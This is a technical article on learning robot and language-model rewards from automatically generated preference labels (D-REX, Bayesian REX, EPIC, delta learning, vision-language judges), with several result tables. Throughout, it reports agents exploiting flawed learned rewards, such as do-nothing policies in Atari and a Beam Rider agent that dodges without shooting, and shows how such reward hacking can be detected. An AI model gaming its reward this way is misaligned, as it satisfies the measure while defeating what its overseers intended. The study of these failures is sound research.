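More data did not reliably help. In Reacher, the agent's true return fell from −13 with 780 pairs to −43 with 52,326, although its success rate rose from 4 to 10 percent. The source of the rollouts doesn't seem to explain the failure either. Tien and colleagues compared noisy expert rollouts with rollouts from successive stages of an agent's training, as in T-REX. The noisy ones led to similar or better performance in Reacher.

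HalfCheetah was an exception when the reward was learned from 7,140 or more pairs. Under the learned reward, the expert then scored about as high as the agent trained on that reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly. HalfCheetah is D-REX's most convincing success, but this simplicity makes it less informative about harder tasks.

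### Choosing what the reward network can see

Tien and colleagues also changed the inputs of the reward network. In Reacher, removing the joint angles and speeds greatly improved the agent, because the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied. Removing irrelevant inputs did not greatly improve the agent in Feeding, where the misleading input was the distance between spoon and mouth, which the reward depends on.

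Hiding too much information from the reward network causes the opposite problem. In another Feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time when the reward network had all the relevant information. Without information about the food, the rate dropped to 4 percent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the reward network, which could not learn the goal without information about the food.

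Masking part of the screen for D-REX involves a trade-off, because it can hide useful information along with an easy clue to progress. In Seaquest, for example, Brown and colleagues hid the oxygen meter to remove such a clue, but running out of oxygen also matters to the player.

A learned reward can fail even when the network's inputs contain all the information it needs. In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network could have worked this out from its inputs, but larger networks, more data and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a good agent. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single input showing whether a scratch had just occurred. This fix requires knowing in advance what counts as success, which a learned reward is supposed to make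 unnecessary.

### Why held-out accuracy doesn't show that a reward is safe

A wrong reward can score well on held-out pairs because they resemble the training data, while optimisation takes the agent away from that data. In the Feeding task, let *x* be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The wrong reward −*x* and the correct reward −|*x*| rank a pair the same way whenever the spoon stays in front. If 1 percent of the held-out pairs include a spoon behind the mouth, the wrong reward can be at least 99 percent accurate. An agent that maximises it will move the spoon to those rare positions behind the mouth.

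Accuracy is also an average, while an optimiser searches for the highest return it can reach. One group of badly overrated states can ruin the policy even if those states almost never occur in the data. Many of the test pairs are easy, because telling an expert from a random policy doesn't require a precise model of the task. If the 60 test rollouts in the experiments by Tien and colleagues were spread evenly over the six noise levels, about 85 percent of the pairs compared runs from different levels.

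A reward with slightly higher accuracy can produce a worse policy. When Tien and colleagues simulated imperfect judges, some rewards with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5 percent. One simulated judge mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of the pairs, yet performance still dropped sharply, and collecting more pairs from that judge seemed to reduce performance further.

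Held-out accuracy is even less informative for D-REX, because the held-out labels also come from noise levels. A network that detects random actions passes this test perfectly. Very high accuracy can even be a warning. A reward that measured the true return exactly would match the labels only as often as the noise ranking agrees with the true return, for example 81 percent of the time. A network that reaches 99 percent on the same kind of pairs must be using something that follows the noise more closely than the return does. This may be a harmless sign of skill, such as good posture, or a trace of the random actions.

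Keeping the agent close to the reward's training data would make held-out accuracy more relevant. Tien and colleagues tried this by training a classifier to distinguish that data from the states and actions of an agent that had strayed from it. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent strayed. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance got worse. They suggest that the agent exploited errors in the classifier, which stayed fixed while the agent trained. Even a reliable penalty would conflict with the purpose of D-REX, since an agent that must stay close to poor behaviour can't improve on it much.

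### Testing the reward on better behaviour

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX's rewards on rollouts better than the demonstrations. They produced these rollouts by training PPO agents on the true reward for longer than the demonstrator. They report a fairly strong correlation between learned and true returns in most tasks. This test is more demanding than held-out accuracy because it covers some of the behaviour the agent should move towards.

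However, the test checks only the kinds of improvement that appear in the better rollouts. In the delivery example, a faster robot with 15 units of progress and the usual 6 collisions has a learned return of 17.7, well above the clone's 12.7, so the wrong reward passes. It fails only on a run like the careful policy's, which has fewer collisions but a lower learned return than the clone. Better rollouts are most useful when they come from someone whose habits differ from the demonstrator's, but in the D-REX experiments they came from the same training algorithm as the demonstrations.

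A user may have no better rollouts, since people often use D-REX because they lack a skilled demonstrator. Good rollouts also don't show how the reward scores strange behaviour, such as a spinning arm.

An alternative is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain that an agent can behave badly under a good reward because the training algorithm failed to optimise it. The agent can also behave well under a bad reward if the reward's errors don't affect the best behaviour in the test environment, and those errors may show up only when the environment changes. Training is also slow. Watching the agent is still essential before using it, but it doesn't establish that the reward is right.

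### Measuring the distance between rewards

Gleave and colleagues propose comparing two rewards directly, without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential shaping, the kind of change to a reward that never affects the best policy. It replaces the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* with

$$R_{\text{adjusted}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\big(m(s') - \bar{m}\big),$$

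where m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in *s* and arriving in a random state, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. If shaping adds a bonus for reaching *s′*, it also lowers the average reward for leaving *s′*, so the added terms cancel the bonus. The EPIC distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

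The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023), which generalises this kind of measure, equivalently describes it as removing the shaping, rescaling both rewards to the same size and taking half the distance between them.

The distance between the true and learned rewards depends on which transitions are used to compare them. Without shaping, if transitions from the delivery robot's noisy runs have 4 collisions for every 9 units of progress, the two rewards rise together, so their correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. If progress and collisions instead vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation falls to 0.36 and the distance rises to 0.57.

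Tien and colleagues compared rewards learned by a larger and a smaller network. On the data used for reward learning, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward, with an EPIC distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233. On the states that the agents visited during training, it was farther from the true reward, with a distance of 0.707 compared with 0.598. A distance of 0.707 corresponds to a correlation of zero, so the larger network's reward had no linear relationship to the true reward on those states.

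Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. For policies that are each optimal for their own reward, the loss in true return is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward. K measures coverage: at every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs in the comparison data. If the agent reaches a transition that the data don't contain, no finite K exists and the guarantee disappears. Even with good coverage, γ = 0.99 makes the multiplier 1,600K, so only a very small distance gives a useful guarantee.

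The larger obstacle is that EPIC compares a learned reward with the true one, which researchers have in a simulator but a D-REX user doesn't. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned from different data or by different methods, since agreement makes them more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods have different weaknesses, but several rewards learned from the same noisy rollouts could all give collisions high values.

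### Looking for disagreement

An ensemble has the same limitation. D-REX averages three networks for its robot tasks, and a user could treat disagreement among them as a warning. But networks that start near zero and train on the same delivery data would all move towards rewarding collisions, so their agreement would show only that training on these data leads to that reward.

Bayesian REX, introduced by Brown, Coleman and colleagues in 2020, looks for disagreement more systematically. It keeps thousands of rewards that fit the preferences and checks whether a policy does well under nearly all of them. In the delivery example, with a progress weight of 1, collision weights of −2, −1, 0 and 0.4 all fit the ranking. Under these rewards, the clone's returns are −2, 4, 10 and 12.4, while the reckless policy's are −50, −20, 10 and 22. The reckless policy's wide spread is a warning that the data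 don't settle whether reckless driving is good.

To make this practical for video games, Brown and colleagues train a neural network to summarise each screen as 64 features. They train it on the ranking loss together with other tasks that need no labels, such as predicting which action led from one screen to the next. They then freeze the network, so a reward is a list of 64 weights.

The program searches the space of weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time at weights that fit the data better. From the current weights *w*, it makes a small random change to get *w′*, rescales the result to length 1, and accepts it with probability

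$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\mathcal{P}\mid w')\,P(w')}{P(\mathcal{P}\mid w)\,P(w)}\right).$$

Here P(𝒫 | w) is the Bradley-Terry probability of all the preference labels, and P(w) is a prior that excludes rewards giving the worst demonstration a negative return. The program always accepts a better fit and sometimes accepts a worse one, so it explores the range of plausible rewards instead of stopping at the best one.

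Each step takes little computation because the program adds up each demonstration's features only once, and calculating a new return then takes 64 multiplications. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 rewards on a laptop in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours of agent training to generate one.

To evaluate a policy, they average its feature totals over 100 runs and calculate its return under every sampled reward. They report the mean and a lower bound, the value that 95 percent of the sampled returns exceed.

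### Can Bayesian REX catch a policy that exploits the reward?

Brown and colleagues tested these bounds by comparing a no-op policy with four partly trained agents. The no-op policy does nothing and can collect reward by surviving for a very long time. The table shows the best of the four agents and the no-op policy, which scored 0 in every game.

| Game | Trained agent, mean | Trained agent, lower bound | No-op, mean | No-op, lower bound |
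|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

The method worked best in Beam Rider, where the no-op policy had the higher mean but a lower bound far below zero. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean alone was enough to reject the no-op policy. The useful test cases are therefore the three games where that policy had the higher mean, and the lower bound clearly exposed it only in Beam Rider. In Breakout, its bound was below the best agent's but still above the weakest agent's 0.5.

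In Seaquest the check failed completely. The no-op policy's lower bound was more than 30 times the trained agent's. Both policies earned an average of about 0.025 per step, which suggests that the no-op policy scored higher because its runs were longer. Almost every sampled reward function gave a positive reward for doing nothing, so there was no disagreement for the check to detect.

The bound can also reject good behaviour. In Breakout, an agent trained on the most probable reward scored 401, while the best demonstration scored 32. But the agent's lower bound was −370, so a cautious user would have chosen an agent that scored 41. Brown and colleagues explain that no demonstration had hit the top layers of bricks, so the data could not rule out that hitting them was bad. A check that penalises unfamiliar behaviour will often penalise the improvements that D-REX is meant to find.

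A subtler exploit in Beam Rider gave a mixed result. An earlier version of the method had produced an agent that dodged left and right between the enemies' lines of fire without shooting them. It scored 2 over 2,000 steps, and Bayesian REX correctly gave it the lowest bound of the three agents tested. But Bayesian REX also showed the pattern Tien and colleagues found, ranking an agent trained on its own learned reward, which scored 649, above one trained on the true reward, which scored 2,135.

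Brown and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five T-REX networks. It gave the no-op policy a very low mean in all five games, including Seaquest, which looks like an improvement on Bayesian REX. In Breakout, however, it gave about −0.39 per step to both the no-op policy and an agent that scored 389, so it seems to have penalised long runs whether or not they were good. In Seaquest, it gave its highest mean to the weakest of the four partly trained agents.

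All of these Atari tests used 12 demonstrations ranked by their true scores. According to Brown and colleagues, the bounds are safe only if the preferences are accurate, the features are good and the random walk explores the weights well. Ranking by noise level makes the first condition harder to meet. The formula also treats every pair as independent evidence, but D-REX's pairs are not independent. Without correction, the sampled rewards could agree much more closely than the data justify.

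### Changing the perturbation or asking a person

An easy way to test whether the learned reward is detecting traces of noise is to make the clone worse in a different way and check that its learned return still falls. For example, the robot could hold each action for ten steps or respond to sensor readings from half a second earlier. It would then run badly without the constant jerks that random actions cause. A reward for speed should give these runs a lower return, while a reward for smoothness may give them a higher one. Adding such runs to the training data would also make jerkiness a less reliable clue to a run's rank.

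The user has to be confident that the new perturbation makes the policy worse. S3RR's experiments on Ant showed that a plausible way of weakening a policy can produce levels in the wrong order. The test would also miss the collision error, since anything that slows the delivery robot is likely to reduce its collisions too.

A person can correct that error with one well-chosen comparison. If they see two runs that each make 10 units of progress, one with 6 collisions and the other with 2, and choose the run with 2, their choice rules out every reward that gives collisions a positive weight. A thousand more comparisons between the clone and a random policy would not rule those rewards out. The person's comparison may need extra weight in training so that the automatic labels don't outweigh it.

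Bayesian REX shows that adding one or two ranked runs can help correct a misleading reward. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one no-op run, ranked below the existing demonstrations, and sampled the rewards again. The no-op policy's mean return under the sampled rewards fell from 2,472 to −322. In Breakout, they added a no-op run as the worst and a run from the high-scoring agent as the best. The lower bound on the no-op policy's return fell from 1 to −13.5, and the high-scoring agent's rose from −370 to 289.

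These corrections worked because the researchers already knew which behaviour to test. A person often can't choose the right comparison until an agent has found the exploit, so they have to watch the trained agent and be ready to correct the reward again. Repeated correction may still not be enough in harder tasks. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten new rollouts from the latest agent, labelled them by true return, and trained the reward and agent further. Held-out error stayed very low, but the agents still performed poorly.

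## Which other ways of making preference labels without people share these assumptions?

D-REX can label a pair of rollouts without examining either one, because it ranks the one with less added noise higher. The same method works wherever someone can deliberately weaken whatever produces the behaviour, and researchers have applied it to language models, image models and robot video. AI judges compare the results directly, so nothing has to be weakened, but they also make mistakes.

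| What supplies the order | What must be true | Example of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level (D-REX) | More random actions lower the return | A little noise frees a stalled clone |
| Model size | The larger model answers better | The smaller model happens to get the sum right |
| Wording of the prompt | The model does what the prompt asks | A request for a rude reply gets a polite one |
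| Quality of the input image | A clear image leads to a better answer | The question doesn't depend on the image |
| Time within a run | Later moments are closer to the goal | The robot drops the object halfway |
| An AI judge | The judge can see and understand what matters | The judge picks whichever image comes second |

### Preferring a weak model to a weaker one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used a smaller model to produce the worse answer in each pair. The larger of two language models from the same family usually writes better answers, so a program can label the larger model's answer to each prompt as preferred. They used these pairs to train a third model that was, on average, about as good as the larger of the two or better. Their hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") even if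 it could already write a better answer than either.

They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without learning a separate reward. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on the preferred answers alone, the language-model equivalent of behavioural cloning.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had built preference data from 271,000 prompts by collecting answers from models with at least 70 billion parameters and paying about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred answer from a small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one, and used no judge. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

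| Training pairs | Score of the preferred model | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data, graded by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

Matching the original data without a strong model is impressive, but the averages make the small models look weaker than they were. On a test of difficult mathematics, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, so Tülu was still behind its supervisor after rising to 42.6. The Llama pairs are a cleaner example, because Llama 3B scored 75.7 on school arithmetic problems and Tülu 76.0, and training on the pairs took Tülu to 81.5. With the Qwen 3B pairs, just over a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers and may reward style as well as substance.

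The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5 percent of the Qwen 3B pairs. Replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's left the final score almost unchanged, at 62.9, so the disagreements did little harm. GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, though. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that its predecessor, GPT-4, agrees with human annotators only about 65 percent of the time.

They also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Tülu's score rose with the quality gap between the two answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. This supports D-REX's rule of dropping pairs with similar noise levels. Tülu got worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to those of the 32- and 14-billion models. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable during training, and the researchers suspect that Tülu was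 unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own. D-REX is unlikely to have this problem because its rollouts are seldom much better than the clone.

### Amplifying a habit on purpose

In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues showed how much this kind of training can amplify a consistent difference, using the number of bold section headings in an answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. But when they trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1.

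The researchers defined more headings as better, so the labels were correct and the model did as they intended. But the training would work the same way if headings were merely a habit of the larger model. A difference of one heading per answer was enough to produce behaviour far outside the data. This makes it more plausible that a D-REX reward could amplify a demonstrator's habits, though the evidence comes from a different training method.

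Geng and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical model that helps explain when such amplification happens. A student and two teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each using its own list of weights, and θ\* is the list that gives only correct answers. If θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the preferred and the rejected teacher, training moves the student, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

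The preferred teacher is closer to θ\*, so this difference points partly towards θ\*. It also contains the teachers' errors, but with thousands of weights, randomly chosen errors rarely line up with the student's own. If the student is right 80 percent of the time and the teachers are right 70 and 60 percent of the time, then with more than 2,000 weights at least 90 percent of teacher pairs improve the student.

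In D-REX, the preferred and rejected rollouts come from the same clone, so random errors describe it poorly. The closest case in this model is a student that prefers its own answers to a weaker teacher's. Substituting the student's weights for θ_c shows that training then helps only if the teacher makes similar but more extreme mistakes. For a student that is right 80 percent of the time and a teacher that is right 70 percent, the correlation between their errors (the parts of their weights that point away from θ\*) must be above about 0.53. If their errors are unrelated, training makes the student's errors worse. Similarly, D-REX corrects the clone's occasional mistakes but may amplify its habitual ones.

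Geng and colleagues tested this case with real models, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The larger model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it suggests that the two models share enough of their mistakes for these labels to help.

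### Earlier attempts with prompts and images

Two studies from 2023 had already ranked language models by how heavily they were handicapped. One of them, *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023), introduced ALMoST, which combines three handicaps: a smaller model, fewer example conversations in the prompt, and worse examples. It ranks five such configurations and fits a reward to the resulting pairs with the same loss as T-REX.

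They admit that their assumptions are "often wrong". They used GPT-4 to judge each configuration against a common baseline 160 times. The three lowest-ranked configurations won 17, 12 and 12 times, so the order among them meant little. The handicaps can also conflict. A 7-billion-parameter model with good examples won 52 times, while a 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary examples won 39.

Filtering therefore mattered a lot. One filter removed evasive answers and pairs whose preferred answer was suspiciously short. With all filters, the reward matched human preferences on 65.2 percent of pairs in a separate dataset. Without the length filter, this fell to 55.5 percent, below the 59.4 percent achieved by always choosing the longer answer. A second filter used a reward trained on data from a question-and-answer website, so human judgement entered the labels indirectly.

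Answer length may also reveal which configuration was handicapped. Kim and colleagues wrote the examples for their top-ranked configuration to encourage longer answers, so a reward could partly predict the ranking from length. Their reward did better than a pure length rule, so it had also learned something else.

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses instructions to make some of a model's replies worse. A program gives the model the same conversation twice, once with a short note asking for a harmless reply and once with a note asking for a harmful one, and labels the first reply as preferred. The two notes should be worded as similarly as possible so that the replies differ in little besides harmfulness. D-REX has no equivalent precaution, since random actions make a robot's movements jerky as well as less effective.

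Such a method could still reward a habit that the word "harmless" triggers, such as refusing to answer. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had people rate the replies for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. They compared RLCD with a method in which the model judges pairs of its own ordinary replies. When a 7-billion-parameter model made the training pairs, RLCD scored 5.62 for harmlessness against the other method's 3.38, and 4.64 for helpfulness against 4.36, so it had not just learned to refuse. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the harmlessness scores were much closer, at 4.71 against 4.29, which suggests that a known order helps most when the available judge is poor.

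*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that using two contrasting prompts doesn't guarantee a better reply, because the model may misunderstand the instruction and its output is partly random. Its method keeps the two prompts but also has the model score its own replies.

A handicap can also apply to the input. SeVa, a 2024 method for models that answer questions about images, corrupts the image to obtain the rejected answer. The label is sound if the corruption hides something the question depends on. If a model calls every dog brown, it makes the same mistake with both images, and the pair can't correct it. If it invents more detail when the image is clear, the labels may reward the invented detail. For image generators, a program can similarly degrade a good picture and label the original as better. Pham, Nguyen and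 colleagues (2026) warn in *DeDPO* that without human supervision such labels can teach a model the wrong preferences.

### Treating later moments as better

In a recording of a successful task, the robot usually finishes closer to the goal than it began, so a program can label later frames as better than earlier ones without adding noise or training a clone. Unlike T-REX's ranking by training time, which ordered whole runs, this rule orders moments within a single run. ReWiND (2025) also plays robot videos backwards to supply examples of failure.

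This method assumes that progress never reverses. Suppose a robot advances steadily for 60 steps of a 100-step run, drops the object, falls back to where it was at step 20, and then advances again at the same speed. About 16 percent of the pairs of moments in that run have the wrong label. These errors partly average out if different runs go wrong at different points, but if every demonstrator fumbles the same awkward grasp, the learned reward may count the fumble as progress.

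Some tasks require steps that look like going backward. To put a cup in a cupboard, a robot opens the door, places the cup and closes the door. Closing the door looks much like opening it in reverse, so a reward that treats rewound video as failure must also depend on where the cup is. Stirring looks the same in both directions, so rewinding it gives no useful label.

Ranking frames by time order can also reward habits that come late in the run. If every recording ends with the arm returning to its resting position, the resting arm appears only in the highest-ranked frames. An agent trained on this reward might go straight to rest without doing the task, unless the reward also depends on the state of the object.

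Time can also be used to check labels from another source. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) scored each frame of a robot's run by how well the image matched a written description of the task. On a successful run, the score should rise over time. They plotted the average score over five expert runs for opening a door and closing a drawer. The scores followed progress much better after they had adjusted the scoring model with a small number of reliable comparisons. This check would expose a reward that falls halfway through a good run, but it would not catch a score that only tracked time.

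### Asking a model to compare the results

A vision-language model takes images and text together, so it can label which of two runs does a task better. This method doesn't assume that the noisier run is worse. If a clone stalls, the model can detect that from the images.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, used Google's Gemini to compare pairs of short segments from simulated robot-arm recordings. Gemini received the first, middle and last frames of each segment, then described and compared the two sequences. A second query turned its answer into a label. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about ten hours. The researchers then trained a policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward network. The table shows success rates in percent.

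| Task | Correct labels | Ties | Success with ties kept | Success with ties dropped | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70.0% | 3.0% | 80.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69.4% | 11.4% | 62.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Slide a plate | 80.7% | 35.5% | 51.1 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Open a safe door | 70.0% | 10.3% | 69.5 | 70.9 | 85.0 |

Between a fifth and a third of the labels were wrong. Dropping the ties helped in every task, and most in the one with the most ties. With only four training runs per result, the smaller gains could be chance, but the consistency across tasks is encouraging. A judge that can label a pair as a tie has an advantage over D-REX, in which the noise levels are the only clue to which pairs are too close to call.

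Wrong labels hurt some tasks much more than others, even when label accuracy was nearly the same. With about 70 percent of labels correct, the policy scored 5 points lower than one trained on true labels in the drawer task and more than 18 points lower in the sweeping task. Cloning the recordings without labels succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average, so the policy didn't have to learn everything from the labels.

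Smaller models judge preferences less accurately. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested two open models, with 16 and 8 billion parameters, that are small enough to query throughout training. Each compared pairs of single images. The larger model chose correctly on 47.7 to 59.4 percent of pairs across four table-top tasks. The smaller model, given a longer prompt, did so on 60.4 to 75.3 percent across three kitchen tasks. Always choosing the image in the same position would have been correct 49.5 percent of the time, and the larger model did worse than that on two of its tasks.

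The 16-billion-parameter model chose the second image in at least 80 percent of comparisons. This bias is fairly harmless if the program shuffles the images, because it then favours each image equally often. It wastes labels but doesn't favour any particular behaviour. Biases that depend on what an image shows are more dangerous. When Müller and Kudenko added a reward fitted to such labels directly to the true reward, it interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in their main comparison. They attribute this to labelling errors that gave the agent the wrong incentives.

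Their own method uses the labels only for potential shaping, on top of a true reward for reaching the goal. The network's output for each state is h(s). Bad labels can then slow learning but can't make a wrong policy optimal. In a test with simulated judges, agents still learned to open a door when every label was wrong, and better labels sped up learning from about 60 percent accuracy upwards. But a D-REX user doesn't have the true reward that this method needs.

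An AI judge depends less on the demonstrator's habits than a noise ranking does. It could mark down a delivery robot for collisions even if the clone collides more often than a random policy. To do so, it needs input that shows the collision and some indication that collisions matter. Three still frames may miss the moment of impact, and a description such as "deliver the parcel" doesn't mention collisions.

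### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

Hybrid methods use quickly computed labels for most pairs and a reliable judge, either a person or a larger model, for the rest. Ghosh and colleagues compute the quick labels by adding up each segment's image-and-text scores and preferring the segment with the larger total. This takes less than 0.009 seconds per pair, compared with about 5 seconds for Gemini.

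The program chooses which pairs to refer to the reliable judge by checking each of the labeling model's labels against the reward network it is training. It keeps the label if the network gives it a reasonably high probability, and reverses it if the probability is below about 1 in 1,000. Pairs in between are candidates for the judge, whose answers also help to correct the labeling model.

On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, this method generally matched an established one that relied entirely on the reliable judge, while using 50 to 80 percent fewer judgements. Using the scores alone led to no meaningful success. Sending the judge random pairs instead of doubtful ones also gave worse results. In one case, a scoring model already corrected on a related task needed 2,500 new judgements, compared with 25,000 for the established method.

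A similar scheme could refer some of D-REX's noise labels to a person, but it would miss the most important errors. The program looks for labels that differ sharply from the reward network's predictions. If the network had been trained on thousands of pairs that wrongly favour a stalled clone, its predictions would match the next such label. The program might even reverse the few correct labels that contradicted the pattern.

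Pham and colleagues avoid this problem by having people label a random sample. They worked on image generators, with 1,250 pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by a vision-language model called Qwen. Qwen agreed with people on about 80 percent of pairs in a separate check. CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image fits a caption, agreed on about 50 percent, no better than a coin toss. Their loss is

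$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{mean}}\ \ell(\text{AI label}) \;+\; \underset{\text{human-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}}\big[\ell(\text{human label}) - \ell(\text{AI label})\big],$$

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. The second term measures how much the AI labels distort the loss on pairs where the human answer is known, and removes that distortion from the total. If the AI prefers vivid colours and people don't, the human sample shows it. On average, the result equals the loss on human labels even if the AI's errors are systematic, and nobody has to know the error rate.

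The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smaller of the two generators tested. Both scores come from models trained to predict human preferences.

| Training labels | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 27.76 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, uncorrected | 21.71 | 27.39 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 Qwen, corrected | 21.91 | 27.80 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 27.79 |

Adding uncorrected AI labels made this generator slightly worse but helped the larger one a little. The corrected loss did about as well as labelling everything by hand, but it also reached a PickScore of 21.90 with CLIP's labels, which agree with people only half the time. Such labels should add almost nothing to the 1,250 human ones, so some of the improvement probably has another cause or is due to chance.

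In principle, a person could correct noise rankings in the same way, by judging a random sample of D-REX's pairs. This would catch a stalled clone that appears in a quarter of the pairs, but it wouldn't show how people feel about behaviour missing from the rollouts, such as a reckless policy that the agent finds only after it starts optimising the reward.
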